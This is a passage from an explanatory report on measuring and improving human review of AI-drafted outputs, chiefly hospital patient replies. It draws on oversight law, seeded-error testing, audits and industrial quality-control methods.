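Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements for what reviewers must be able to do. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, override those outputs and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone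 acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, criticised the draft Act for demanding effective oversight with little guidance on how to achieve it. The final text does much the same. It requires that an overseer be *able* to override the system, and an organisation could meet that requirement with reviewers who rarely notice when they should override it. Laux suggests designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, for instance by having several people decide together, limiting their terms and letting those affected challenge the result.

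The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with some exceptions. A company might therefore try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that a clinician usually makes the formal decision in medicine, so the review meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

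Regulators and courts have narrowed this loophole. Guidance from European data protection authorities, which Laux quotes, requires oversight to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The decision can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the final refusal.

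The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. People affected by significant solely automated decisions can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, adds in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant factors and have the authority to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its outputs, the decisions may count as solely automated.

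This is closer to the question of what reviewers do, but agreement is a poor measure of it. As with unedited notes, frequent agreement may only mean that the model is good. And a reviewer who overturns a random tenth of the outputs influences the decisions, but she catches only 10% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct outputs, so her d′ is zero.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, is narrower and easier to apply. Before a health insurer denies a claim or a prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity, a medical director must review the denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on another source's recommendation, which would include an AI system's. The rule covers denials because they can leave a patient without treatment. It doesn't set a minimum time for each review, and a director with hundreds of denials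 a day has very little time for each one. An insurer's records may also show who reviewed a case but not how.

Two non-binding proposals would judge oversight by how well it works. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. It suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume that the system is making the decisions and design their oversight accordingly. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, criticises American policies that require only that a person can technically step in. He proposes that agencies test whether their staff can still detect a system's failures after using it for a long time. For this test, an agency would need cases in which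 it already knew that the system was wrong.

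## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

To calculate a catch rate, a hospital has to know how many drafts were wrong and how many of those its doctors caught. Its review log contains neither number. The log records which drafts doctors rejected or edited, but not which of those were wrong, and it has no entry for errors that nobody noticed.

The share of drafts that doctors reject combines three quantities that the log can't separate:

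rejection rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

Two clinics can therefore have the same rejection rate and very different reviewers.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 40 | 50 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 94% | 94% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 25% |
| Wrong drafts that escape | 10 | 150 |

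A change in the rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. Torbeck (2010), in *Statistical Solutions*, describes a manufacturer whose inspectors usually rejected 2% to 5% of vials because of spots on the stoppers. Over several weeks, the rate rose to more than 20%. One inspector had mentioned seeing more spots than usual, and the others began to look harder. Nobody had defined how big a spot had to be to count, and supervisors couldn't see some of the spots even when inspectors pointed to them. The company gave each inspector a card with reference spots, and the rate returned to 2% to 5% within one shift.

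A hospital needs a written definition of an error before it measures how many errors its doctors catch. Otherwise, an assessor who counts clumsy phrasing as an error and one who counts only clinical mistakes will report different catch rates for the same doctor.

### Test sets with known defects

Manufacturers test inspectors on items with known defects, so they know the total number of defects there were to find. Makers of injectable medicines have detailed procedures for this, because a glass splinter or fibre in a vial can harm a patient. The steps below come from FDA's non-binding draft *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021); Shabushnig (2022), in *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products*; and an industry guide by Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025), *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*.

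1. The manufacturer builds a library of defective vials from production rejects and imitations, and adds new kinds of defect as they appear.
2. Trained inspectors confirm that each defect is visible under normal conditions.
3. Quality staff mix defective vials with good ones and hide which is which. A typical set has 300 to 500 vials, of which 30 to 50 are defective.
4. The inspector works through the set at her normal pace, which is about three or four vials a minute.
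5. Quality staff count the defects she caught and the good vials she rejected. Shabushnig would allow her to reject at most 5% of the good ones.
6. A new inspector has to pass three times in a row, and then again at least once a year.

Shabushnig recommends testing inspectors at the end of a shift, when they are most tired. Posset and colleagues doubt that this works, because an inspector whose job may depend on the result will be nervous, and adrenaline counteracts fatigue. If they are right, a good score is weak evidence of how well an inspector performs at the end of an ordinary shift.

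Luck can also decide whether an inspector meets a simple pass mark. Posset and colleagues would require new inspectors to find every critical defect in the set. An inspector with a 90% chance of finding each of ten critical defects will find all ten only 35% of the time, and three times in a row only 4% of the time. Such a rule makes sense only for defects that a competent inspector almost never misses.

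### The Knapp test

USP, which sets quality standards for American medicines, describes visual inspection as "a probabilistic process" in its guidance *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*. The same inspector may reject a vial in the morning and accept it in the afternoon. Knapp and Kushner used this finding to develop a way to compare inspection methods, including automated ones, in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (1980).

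In an example from the pharmaceutical industry association A3P (2023), five inspectors each examine the same vials ten times. This gives 50 verdicts per vial, and the share of rejections is the vial's estimated probability of rejection. Vials below 30% are in the accept zone, vials from 30% to just under 70% are in the grey zone, and vials at 70% or above are in the reject zone. The counts below are invented.

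| Vial | Rejections out of 50 | Probability of rejection | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 96% | Reject |
| B | 40 | 80% | Reject |
| C | 36 | 72% | Reject |
| D | 22 | 44% | Grey |
| E | 4 | 8% | Accept |

The average for the three vials in the reject zone is 83%, which manufacturers call the reject zone efficiency. To replace its inspectors with a machine, a company runs the same vials through the machine at least ten times, and the machine should do at least as well as the inspectors did. Even with 50 verdicts, the true probability for vial C could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, so it may belong in the grey zone.

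Vials are sorted into zones by what inspectors reject, so a vial with a splinter that nobody sees goes in the accept zone with the clean ones. This is acceptable for checking that a machine is no worse than people, but a hospital that copied the method would class a draft with an invented quotation as correct if every doctor missed the invention. The hospital should decide which drafts are wrong by checking them against the record, and use repeated reviews only to learn which errors are hard to catch. It would also do better to have 50 doctors read each draft once than to have five read it ten times, because people remember what they have read.

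### Agreement between reviewers

Engineers also test whether inspectors agree. Several inspectors judge the same parts more than once without seeing earlier verdicts. The engineers then compare each inspector's verdicts with her own earlier ones, with her colleagues' and with the right answers. If nearly all the parts are good, inspectors will agree on most of them by chance, so many studies report kappa, which corrects for this:

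κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two doctors review the same 100 drafts and each rejects 10, but only 4 drafts are rejected by both. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that both accept, or 88% of the drafts. If each had rejected 10% at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. That is low for an agreement rate of 88%, because each doctor accepted six of the ten drafts the other rejected.

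Two doctors can agree often and still catch few errors, since they also agree when both overlook a missing allergy. Comparing a doctor's judgments with the right answers avoids this problem, but kappa still depends on the share of drafts that are wrong. A doctor with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2% has a kappa of 0.78 if half the drafts are wrong and 0.41 if 1% are. Reporting the two rates themselves is clearer.

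Agreement studies are most useful before the hospital measures catch rates. If experts can't agree whether a draft is wrong, as sometimes happened with the teachers' scores in *EduPanel*, that draft is a poor test of whether a reviewer catches errors.

### Catch rates for small and large flaws

An average catch rate can hide the fact that inspectors nearly always find large cracks and rarely find small ones. Engineers who test parts without damaging them therefore estimate the probability of detection for each flaw size. Meyer, Lareau and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection*, describe how this works for nuclear plants. Several teams inspect test blocks with known flaws, and the engineers fit an S-shaped curve to the hits and misses:

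probability of detection = e^(b₁ + b₂a) ÷ (1 + e^(b₁ + b₂a))

Here a is the size of the flaw, and b₁ and b₂ are the values that make the observed hits and misses most likely. If b₁ is −4 and b₂ is 2 per millimetre, inspectors find 12% of 1 mm cracks, 50% of 2 mm cracks and 88% of 3 mm cracks.

A common standard is the flaw size that inspectors find at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. To show this directly for one size, inspectors have to find every flaw in a set of at least 29, because a team that finds 90% of such flaws would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047). If they miss one, the set has to contain at least 46 flaws. Meyer and colleagues note that critics consider the standard arbitrary.

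Some AI errors vary in size, like the planted scores in *EduPanel*. A hospital could plant doses that are 1.5, 2 and 10 times the correct dose and plot the share that doctors catch at each size. A missing allergy has no obvious size, so the hospital would have to measure omissions separately.

Meyer and colleagues also warn that averaging across inspectors can make inspection look safer than it is, and suggest basing estimates on the weaker results. If half of a hospital's doctors catch 95% of errors and half catch 65%, the average is 80%, but a patient whose reply goes to a weaker doctor for review is less protected than that.

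### Projecting fake weapons into real luggage

A test set measures people who know they are taking a test. Many airports also measure their security screeners during normal work, with a system called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system tells her whether it was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 discussion of it by the psychologist Donald Broadbent that mentions radar monitors and industrial inspection.

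*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines how many projected threat images a screener has to see before her score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. The study used four years of data from a European airport, with 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projections. The system added a projection to 2.9% of bags.

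On average, a screener's score needed 125 projections to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Suppose a hospital plants errors in 3% of the 40 drafts a doctor reviews each day, so that she sees 1.2 planted errors a day. If doctors differ from each other as much as screeners do, her score would take about 178 working days to reach 0.8. Hospitals should therefore be slow to rank individual doctors on such scores.

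The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projections had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items. Projection scores can therefore be used to compare screeners or track whether a team is improving, but they overstate the share of real threats that screeners catch.

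Projection scores also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of them, starting with the easiest, once the average score approaches 90%.

The researchers couldn't calculate a false alarm rate from the system's count of other bags that screeners rejected, because many of those rejections were for large bottles of liquid or electronics that passengers had left in their bags.

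### Seeding errors among AI outputs

A hospital could plant errors in AI drafts in much the same way. These seeded errors are best modeled on mistakes the AI has made, which the hospital can collect from complaints, corrections and audits. Staff take a correct draft, introduce the same kind of mistake and leave everything else alone. An expert then confirms that the original was right, that the altered version is wrong, and that the reviewer has enough information to discover this. If the reviewer doesn't, staff should record the error as one that review can't catch.

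The planted errors should cover every type of error the model makes, and the hospital should report the results for each type separately. In this invented example, doctors catch 40 of the 50 planted errors.

| Type of error | Seeds caught | Share of the model's real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word, visible from the draft alone | 20 of 20 | 10% |
| Wrong dose or date | 16 of 20 | 30% |
| Omission | 4 of 10 | 60% |

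Reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors overall. But most of the model's real errors are omissions, and reviewers catch only 40% of those. Weighting the catch rate for each error type by its share of the model's real errors gives 0.1 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.6 × 40%, or 58%. Seeding too many easy errors can therefore greatly overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

Hiding the seeds takes care. *Which Test Sets are used in the 100% Visual Inspection?* warns that people with a little experience easily recognise defective vials that staff have marked with ultraviolet ink. Reviewers could similarly recognise a seeded draft if it arrives at an odd hour or concerns a patient nobody has heard of. Putting the error in the draft reply to a real message avoids most of these clues. Seeds should also be rare. If one draft in ten were seeded, matching the share of defective vials in a typical test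 set, the measured catch rate would probably be too high, because reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common (the prevalence effect). Seeding drafts all the time may keep reviewers more alert, but then the measured rate no longer applies once seeding stops.

The software must block every seeded draft from being sent to a patient, whatever the reviewer decides, and staff should check each day that they can account for all of these drafts. After each decision, the software should immediately reveal the seeded error and give the reviewer the original draft to review. Waiting until the end of the week would be dangerous, because a doctor who reads in a seeded draft that a patient's potassium is high may order a test or phone the patient. It is better not to seed errors in urgent messages.

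A doctor should be scored as catching a planted error only if she corrects it or rejects the draft. If she only makes other edits, that should count as a miss.

A doctor who rejected every draft would catch every error, so the hospital also has to measure false alarms. To do that, it needs to include drafts that experts have confirmed are correct, and count how often doctors reject them or change their meaning, not just their style.

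### How precise the result is

Fifty seeds are a small sample, so a catch rate of 80% could partly be luck. Wilson's formula gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 caught out of 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The hospital can rule out that its doctors catch nearly every error, but it can't tell whether they miss one in nine or one in three. For the omissions alone, where the doctors caught 4 out of 10, the interval runs from about 17% to 69%.

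If reviewers catch 200 of 250 seeded errors, the interval narrows to about 75% to 84%. Twenty-five doctors who each see ten seeded errors can supply those results within a few weeks, although ten is far too few to judge any one doctor. The formula also assumes that the results are independent. If all 25 doctors see the same ten drafts, the hospital learns a lot about those ten errors and little about others.

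### Re-examining accepted outputs

Seeding shows how reviewers handle known errors. To find out how many real errors they miss, the hospital can have someone else closely examine a random sample of the drafts they accepted. Drug manufacturers similarly recheck a sample of accepted vials after inspecting every one. Torbeck describes samples of 200 to 500 units as a "sanity check" on whether the main inspection has broken down, and Posset and colleagues would let the second inspectors work without time limits.

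If auditors examine 300 accepted drafts and find no errors, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all accepted drafts are wrong. If 1% were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. For any sample with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

This assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 80%, an audit with no findings shows that the share of drafts with an error they would notice is below 1%. The limit for all errors is 1% ÷ 0.8, or about 1.25%. At a catch rate of 50%, it would be 2%.

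The auditors' catch rate has to be measured on errors that a reviewer has already missed, which tend to be the hard ones. One way to do this is to include planted errors that the first reviewers missed in the audit sample. The auditors should also see the full record, since otherwise they will miss any errors that the reviewers couldn't see.

A clean audit doesn't show that reviewers catch errors, because there may have been few errors to catch. If 0.5% of drafts are wrong and doctors approve every draft unread, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no errors. *Reliability After Inspection* (Davidson, 1975), a NASA paper, makes the same point about structures. How much one can trust a part that has passed inspection depends on how well the inspection detects flaws and how likely the part was to be sound beforehand.

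The hospital can combine an audit with its records to estimate how many real errors reviewers catch:

catch rate = real errors caught ÷ (real errors caught + estimated escapes)

Suppose doctors correct expert-confirmed errors in 400 of 10,000 drafts and send the other 9,600. Auditors check 300 of the sent drafts and find errors in 3. If the auditors catch 80% of errors, about 1.25% of the sent drafts, or 120, were wrong. The doctors' catch rate is then 400 ÷ 520, or 77%. Because the audit found only three errors, the plausible range is about 53% to 91%, and the hospital would need a much larger sample or several months of audits to get a firm figure. The estimate is still useful because it doesn't depend on how realistic the seeded errors are. If doctors catch 90% of seeded errors but repeated audits suggest they catch only 60% of real ones, the seeded errors are probably too easy.

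### Errors that nobody thought to seed

A hospital can only seed errors that someone has thought of. Sanquist and colleagues report that American nuclear inspectors must pass blind tests on samples with known flaws but have still missed detectable flaws in the field. At the North Anna plant, they missed five large flaws in a weld with a tapered shape that the industry's standard test pieces didn't include. The plant had instead qualified the examination on its own mock-ups, in tests that weren't blind.

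An AI model can similarly make new kinds of mistakes after an update, or when doctors start using it for a new kind of message. The old seeded errors would still give a catch rate of 80%, but that rate wouldn't measure how many of the new errors reviewers catch. Audits are a better way to find new errors, as long as the auditors look for anything wrong instead of only checking for known types. Staff can then add the new errors to the seed library, as manufacturers do with new defects.

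Reviewers can't see some errors. One of Davidson's calculations deals with structures with parts that inspectors can't reach, whose reliability inspection can't improve. If a fifth of a model's errors depend on records that doctors can't open, and doctors catch 80% of the rest, they catch 64% of all errors. A seeding programme that left out the hidden errors would still give a catch rate of 80%.

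## Reducing errors before they reach the reviewer

If too many wrong drafts reach patients, a hospital can get its doctors to catch more errors or reduce the number of errors in the drafts they review. If 5% of drafts are wrong and doctors catch 80% of those, 10 in every 1,000 drafts go out with an error. The hospital could halve that number by raising the catch rate to 90% or by cutting the error rate to 2.5%, though the prevalence effect might mean it has to cut the error rate a little further. Changing how the software produces drafts can also remove errors that doctors can't catch because they can't open the records needed to spot them.

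### Why factories stopped relying on final inspection

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, argued that most defects come from the system in which people work, including its materials, designs and machines. He called these system-wide faults "common causes" and called faults specific to one worker or machine "special causes". He attributed about 85% of defects to common causes and 15% to special causes, but only as a rough indication from his own experience.

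One of his examples is a small shoe manufacturer whose sewing machine operators lost a lot of time rethreading their machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness. Tests showed that the cause was the cheap thread he had bought, and the operators could not buy better thread themselves. Doctors are in the same position if the software leaves allergies out of the records it gives the model. They can correct each draft, but only the hospital or the vendor can stop the error from recurring.

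In another example, 150 drivers at a trucking company made 617 recorded mistakes in a year, an average of 4.1 each, such as signing for ten cartons and collecting nine. Deming calculated that if mistakes fell on drivers at random, hardly anyone would make 12 or more, since (√4.1 + 1.5)² is about 12. Seven drivers did, but they accounted for only 18% of the mistakes and turned out to have unusually difficult routes or very high mileage. The company had been sending drivers the same warning letter for every mistake, whether it was their first of the year or their fifteenth. Deming objected that this blamed most of them for faults of the system. A hospital that emails its doctors about every error they miss may also be blaming most of them for faults of the system.

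If the system causes most defects, sorting bad products from good ones does not make the next batch any better. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* quotes Deming's *Out of the Crisis*, which credits the quality engineer Harold Dodge with the line "You can not inspect quality into a product". Hunter adds that inspection still helps to show when a process has gone wrong and whether an attempt to improve it has worked.

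American drug regulators take a similar view. FDA's *PAT* (2004), a guidance document on monitoring drug production, says that "quality cannot be tested into products". It points out that manufacturers often blend ingredients for a fixed time, such as ten minutes, even though raw materials vary. A manufacturer that measures the mixture as it blends can adjust the time instead of discovering a bad batch afterwards. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) asks manufacturers to show that a process can consistently make good products before they sell any. It also requires checks during production, even when the process is well designed.

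When defects are as rare as one in a million, a manufacturer learns almost nothing by looking for them, so Drury, in the paper by See and colleagues, suggests watching for shifts in the process instead. Suppose shaft diameters follow a normal curve and a shaft is too thick if it is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in a million. If a worn tool raises the average by one standard deviation, about 88 in a million will be too thick. An inspector who never misses a defect would still have a 92% chance of finding none in 1,000 shafts. But if someone measures just 25 shafts, there is a 98% chance that their average diameter will be clearly outside its normal range.

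### Products that still need sorting

Final inspection never disappeared from manufacturing. According to Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, even the best car manufacturers test every engine, and people still look over the paint. Deming made an exception for integrated circuits because nobody knew how to make them all work. In Electronic Design's *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?*, a chip engineer reports that perhaps 80% to 93% of the chips on a wafer pass the first test, and that his company tests the chips again after packaging.

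AI drafts with an error rate of several per cent are more like chips than car engines, so there is a good case for checking all of them. But chip makers use automatic equipment that gives consistent results, while a hospital has to rely on doctors who may miss most of the errors.

In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming gave a rule for deciding whether to inspect the output of a stable process. Inspect everything if the defect rate is higher than the cost of checking one item divided by the cost of letting a defect through, and otherwise inspect nothing. That assumes perfect inspectors. For reviewers who miss some errors, and ignoring the cost of false alarms, review is worthwhile if:

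error rate × catch rate × cost of an escape > cost of reviewing one output

If a review costs $4, 5% of outputs contain errors and reviewers catch 85% of those errors, review pays for itself when an uncaught error costs more than about $94. If only 0.5% of outputs contain errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, an uncaught error has to cost more than about $1,333. A hospital with a much better model might therefore stop reviewing replies about opening hours but keep reviewing replies about doses.

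### Control charts

A control chart helps staff decide whether a process has changed or a bad week was just bad luck. They check a sample at regular intervals, plot the result and investigate if it falls outside limits calculated from earlier results. For outputs that are either wrong or right, Ontario Tech University's *Statistical quality control* lists the p chart, which plots the share that are wrong. Its usual limits are:

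p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the average error rate and n is the number of outputs in each sample. Suppose experts check 500 random drafts a week and find that 4% are wrong on average. The limits are about 1.4% and 6.6%, so anything from 7 to 33 errors is ordinary variation. A week with 34 or more errors needs investigating, and so does a week with 6 or fewer, since the experts may have become less careful.

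If the error rate doubles to 8%, the first week's sample has an 86% chance of exceeding the upper limit. If it rises only to 5%, it will take about five months on average for a sample to exceed the limit. Tighter limits would reveal small changes sooner but cause more false alarms. With the usual limits, Maghsoodloo expects 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, or about one every seven years for a weekly chart.

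A process can stay within its control limits and still produce drafts that aren't good enough, because the limits are calculated from the process's own results. Deming notes that a process can be stable "in a climate of mild but uniform carelessness". A steady 4% error rate may be far too high for drug doses.

Deming also warns that workers who adjust a stable process after every defect will make it more variable. A hospital that rewrites the model's instructions after each bad draft risks the same thing, since a change that fixes one draft may spoil others. But if the hospital can trace an error to a definite cause, such as an outdated guideline in the instructions, it should fix that cause without waiting for a signal on the chart.

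A single chart of errors across all drafts can hide a serious problem. For example, a new version of the model might make fewer mistakes in paperwork but more in replies about medication.

| Drafts checked each week | Wrong with old version | Wrong with new version |
|---|---|---|
| 400 about paperwork | 12 (3%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| 100 about medication | 8 (8%) | 14 (14%) |
| All 500 | 20 (4%) | 20 (4%) |

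The overall rate hasn't moved, so the hospital needs a separate chart for each task and should mark on it when the model changed. Even then, 14% is within the limits for a sample of 100 medication drafts, because the upper limit is about 16%. The hospital would do better to test the new version on a larger set of old medication messages before switching. Separate charts also produce more false alarms, about five or six a year for forty weekly charts.

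For very rare errors, the hospital could follow Drury's advice and track things that tend to change before errors appear. For example, it could record how many entries from the patient's record the software gives the model for each draft. If the average suddenly drops from 12 to 9, someone should find out why before a patient complains. Software can count these entries for every draft with almost no extra work, which it can't do for errors. The hospital would still have to confirm that drafts with fewer entries contain more errors.

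### Acceptance sampling

In acceptance sampling, a buyer or manufacturer checks a random sample from a batch and releases or rejects the whole batch based on the result. The University of Houston's *Quality Control* describes the aim of acceptance sampling as keeping batches with too many defective units out of the manufacturing system. The AI counterpart of a batch is a large job that finishes before anyone uses the results, such as extracting the smoking history from 10,000 patient records.

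Suppose staff check 100 of the records and release the batch only if they find no errors. The chance that a batch passes is (1 − error rate)^100.

| Share of the batch that is wrong | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A batch of 10,000 records with a 1% error rate passes 37% of the time, and about 100 errors then go into use. If the staff catch only 80% of the errors in the sample, the batch passes 45% of the time.

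Sampling doesn't help if every record has the same independent 1% chance of being wrong. Whether a batch passes or fails is then a matter of luck, and the unchecked records in both kinds of batch are equally likely to be wrong. Deming makes the related point that acceptance sampling can't add quality.

Checking a sample works much better when some batches are far worse than others. If the software attached the wrong patients' records, for example, 5% or more of the cases in a batch might be wrong, and the batch would almost certainly fail the check. Hospitals can use a sample of 100 to stop a batch like this, but they need another method if an error rate of 1% is too high.

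### Making errors impossible or obvious

Manufacturers also design work so that a mistake is impossible or easy to see. IndustryWeek's *Quality Words from Dr. Deming* (2025) connects this practice, known as poka-yoke or mistake-proofing, with Deming's call for built-in quality. For example, a plug with one wide pin fits its socket only the right way round. In another example, which the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo made famous, workers sometimes forgot one of the two springs in a switch. They began putting two springs in a small dish before assembling each switch, so that if they forgot one, they would see it left in the dish.

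An organisation can prevent some errors by limiting what the model writes. If ordinary software copies the dose from the medication list into the draft, the model can't miscopy it. If a legal tool lets the model choose only from cases in a court database, the model can't invent one. It can still cite a real case for something the court never decided, as happened in the Illinois brief, so a lawyer has to read the case.

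Shingo's dish suggests a way to deal with omissions. The software could list each question in the patient's message with a space beneath it for the answer, so that an unanswered question leaves a gap. It could also block signing while any gap remains. In Zhou and colleagues' study, this would have held back all 16 signed notes that still had a transcriptionist's blank, although a hurried doctor might have typed in a guess.

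The list must come from a source other than the model's draft. In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a Michigan drug manufacturer that had used AI to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI* reports that the firm had not validated its production process and told investigators, "The AI never told us it was required." Comparing the AI's documents with a list of the legal requirements would have revealed the omission, which careful reading alone might have missed. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Won't Get Fooled Again* quotes the letter, in which FDA told the firm that it must review AI-generated documents for accuracy and compliance.

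### Automatic checks and narrower tasks

Software can also check a finished draft before a person sees it by looking up each citation, comparing each figure with its source, and rejecting a date in the wrong format or a dose outside the normal range. Looking up a citation in a database is much safer than asking another model whether the citation is real. In *Flycatcher*, the AI reviews left invented cases in the brief.

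These checks may reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers by less than expected if they remove errors that reviewers would have caught anyway. For instance, in the invented seeding example, out of every 50 errors, doctors caught all 5 wrong words, 80% of the 15 wrong doses or dates, and 40% of the 30 omissions.

| Change | Errors that reach the doctors | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
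| None | 50 | 21 |
| Software removes 90% of wrong doses and dates | 36.5 | 18.3 |
| A fuller record halves the omissions | 35 | 12 |

The two changes remove about the same number of errors before review, but halving the omissions prevents more than three times as many errors from getting past the doctors. A hospital should therefore choose its automatic checks based on which errors its doctors miss and how serious those errors are. After the software removes the wrong doses and dates, the doctors are as careful as before, but their overall catch rate falls from 58% to about 50% because the remaining errors are harder to catch.

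Another option is to stop using AI for the tasks where it makes the most mistakes. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors, and 26 are in the 200 replies about new symptoms. If doctors write these replies themselves, the AI's errors fall by more than half and it still drafts 80% of the replies. The extra time could be small, as it was at the Dutch hospital, though doctors there chose which replies to write themselves and may have chosen easier ones. Doctors will also make some errors in the replies they write.

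### Sending difficult outputs to people with more time

An organisation can also give reviewers more time for outputs that are likely to be wrong. Suppose reviewers have 1,500 minutes to check 1,000 drafts that contain 50 errors in total. If they spend 90 seconds on each draft, and the average search time is also 90 seconds, they catch 63% of the errors under the search formula used earlier.

The hospital could instead have the AI mark the 200 drafts it is least sure about. Reviewers would spend four and a half minutes on each of those and 45 seconds on each of the others. They would catch 95% of the errors in the marked drafts and 39% of those in the rest.

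| How reviewers spend the 1,500 minutes | Errors in the 200 marked drafts | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time on every draft | Not applicable | 31.6 | 18.4 |
| More time on marked drafts, good marking | 35 | 39.2 | 10.8 |
| More time on marked drafts, random marking | 10 | 25.2 | 24.8 |

Good marking prevents about 40% of the errors that would otherwise get past reviewers, without any extra work. But if the AI is no better than chance at identifying its own errors, more of them get through than if reviewers had treated all drafts alike. In this example, the method helps only if at least 22 of the 50 errors are in marked drafts.

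A model can be confidently wrong for ordinary reasons. If the software doesn't give it the patient's allergies, it may be just as sure of its answer as if it had them. The reviewer, who has 45 seconds, then gets one of the hardest errors to find. She may also assume that an unmarked draft is safe, as people seem to have done in the 2025 experiment on hiding an AI's least certain outputs.

The hospital can reduce this risk by also choosing drafts according to what could go wrong, based on the patient's message and record, even when the model is confident. The draft that called a child's ketoacidosis a stomach bug would look like a low-risk reply to software that read only the draft, but a simple rule could send every message about a vomiting child to someone with more time. The hospital should also give a random sample of the confident drafts a full review. If those contain many errors, the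 marking isn't working.

Evidence that such routing works in practice is still limited. Directing reviewers to the riskiest cases did well in the simulation of food benefits, but the simulation assumed how often reviewers would succeed. It also estimated risk with a statistical model trained on past cases, rather than using an AI's confidence in its own answer.

### Where the comparison with factories fails

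Under FDA's 2004 guidance, a process is well understood when people have identified and explained all the critical sources of variation, the process manages that variation, and people can reliably predict the quality of the product. FDA warns that a good record may not be enough to show this. A hospital that uses a vendor's language model will struggle to meet these conditions. It may know that 8% of medication drafts were wrong last month without knowing why those particular drafts were wrong.

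This is difficult partly because many AI outputs have no fixed specification. A wheel fails if its imbalance exceeds a stated limit, but two good doctors can write quite different replies to the same patient. The hospital can still require, for example, that a reply answer every question and that its doses match the medication list. Process control works for requirements like these, but less well for clinical judgement.

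The inputs also vary more than a factory's materials. A manufacturer can send back steel that doesn't meet its requirements, but a hospital can't refuse a patient's message for being unusual. The error rate may rise during a flu epidemic even if the software hasn't changed.

A model update may also make the system's output unpredictable overnight, and a hospital whose vendor controls the updates may not hear about it. According to Deming, a manufacturer can predict tomorrow's output only while the process stays in statistical control. FDA expects drug manufacturers to keep a process under control when their materials, equipment or procedures change, and a hospital could similarly require notice of updates in its contract. Unlike a factory, the hospital can then run thousands of old messages through the new version before any patient receives a reply, although having people judge the results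 is expensive.

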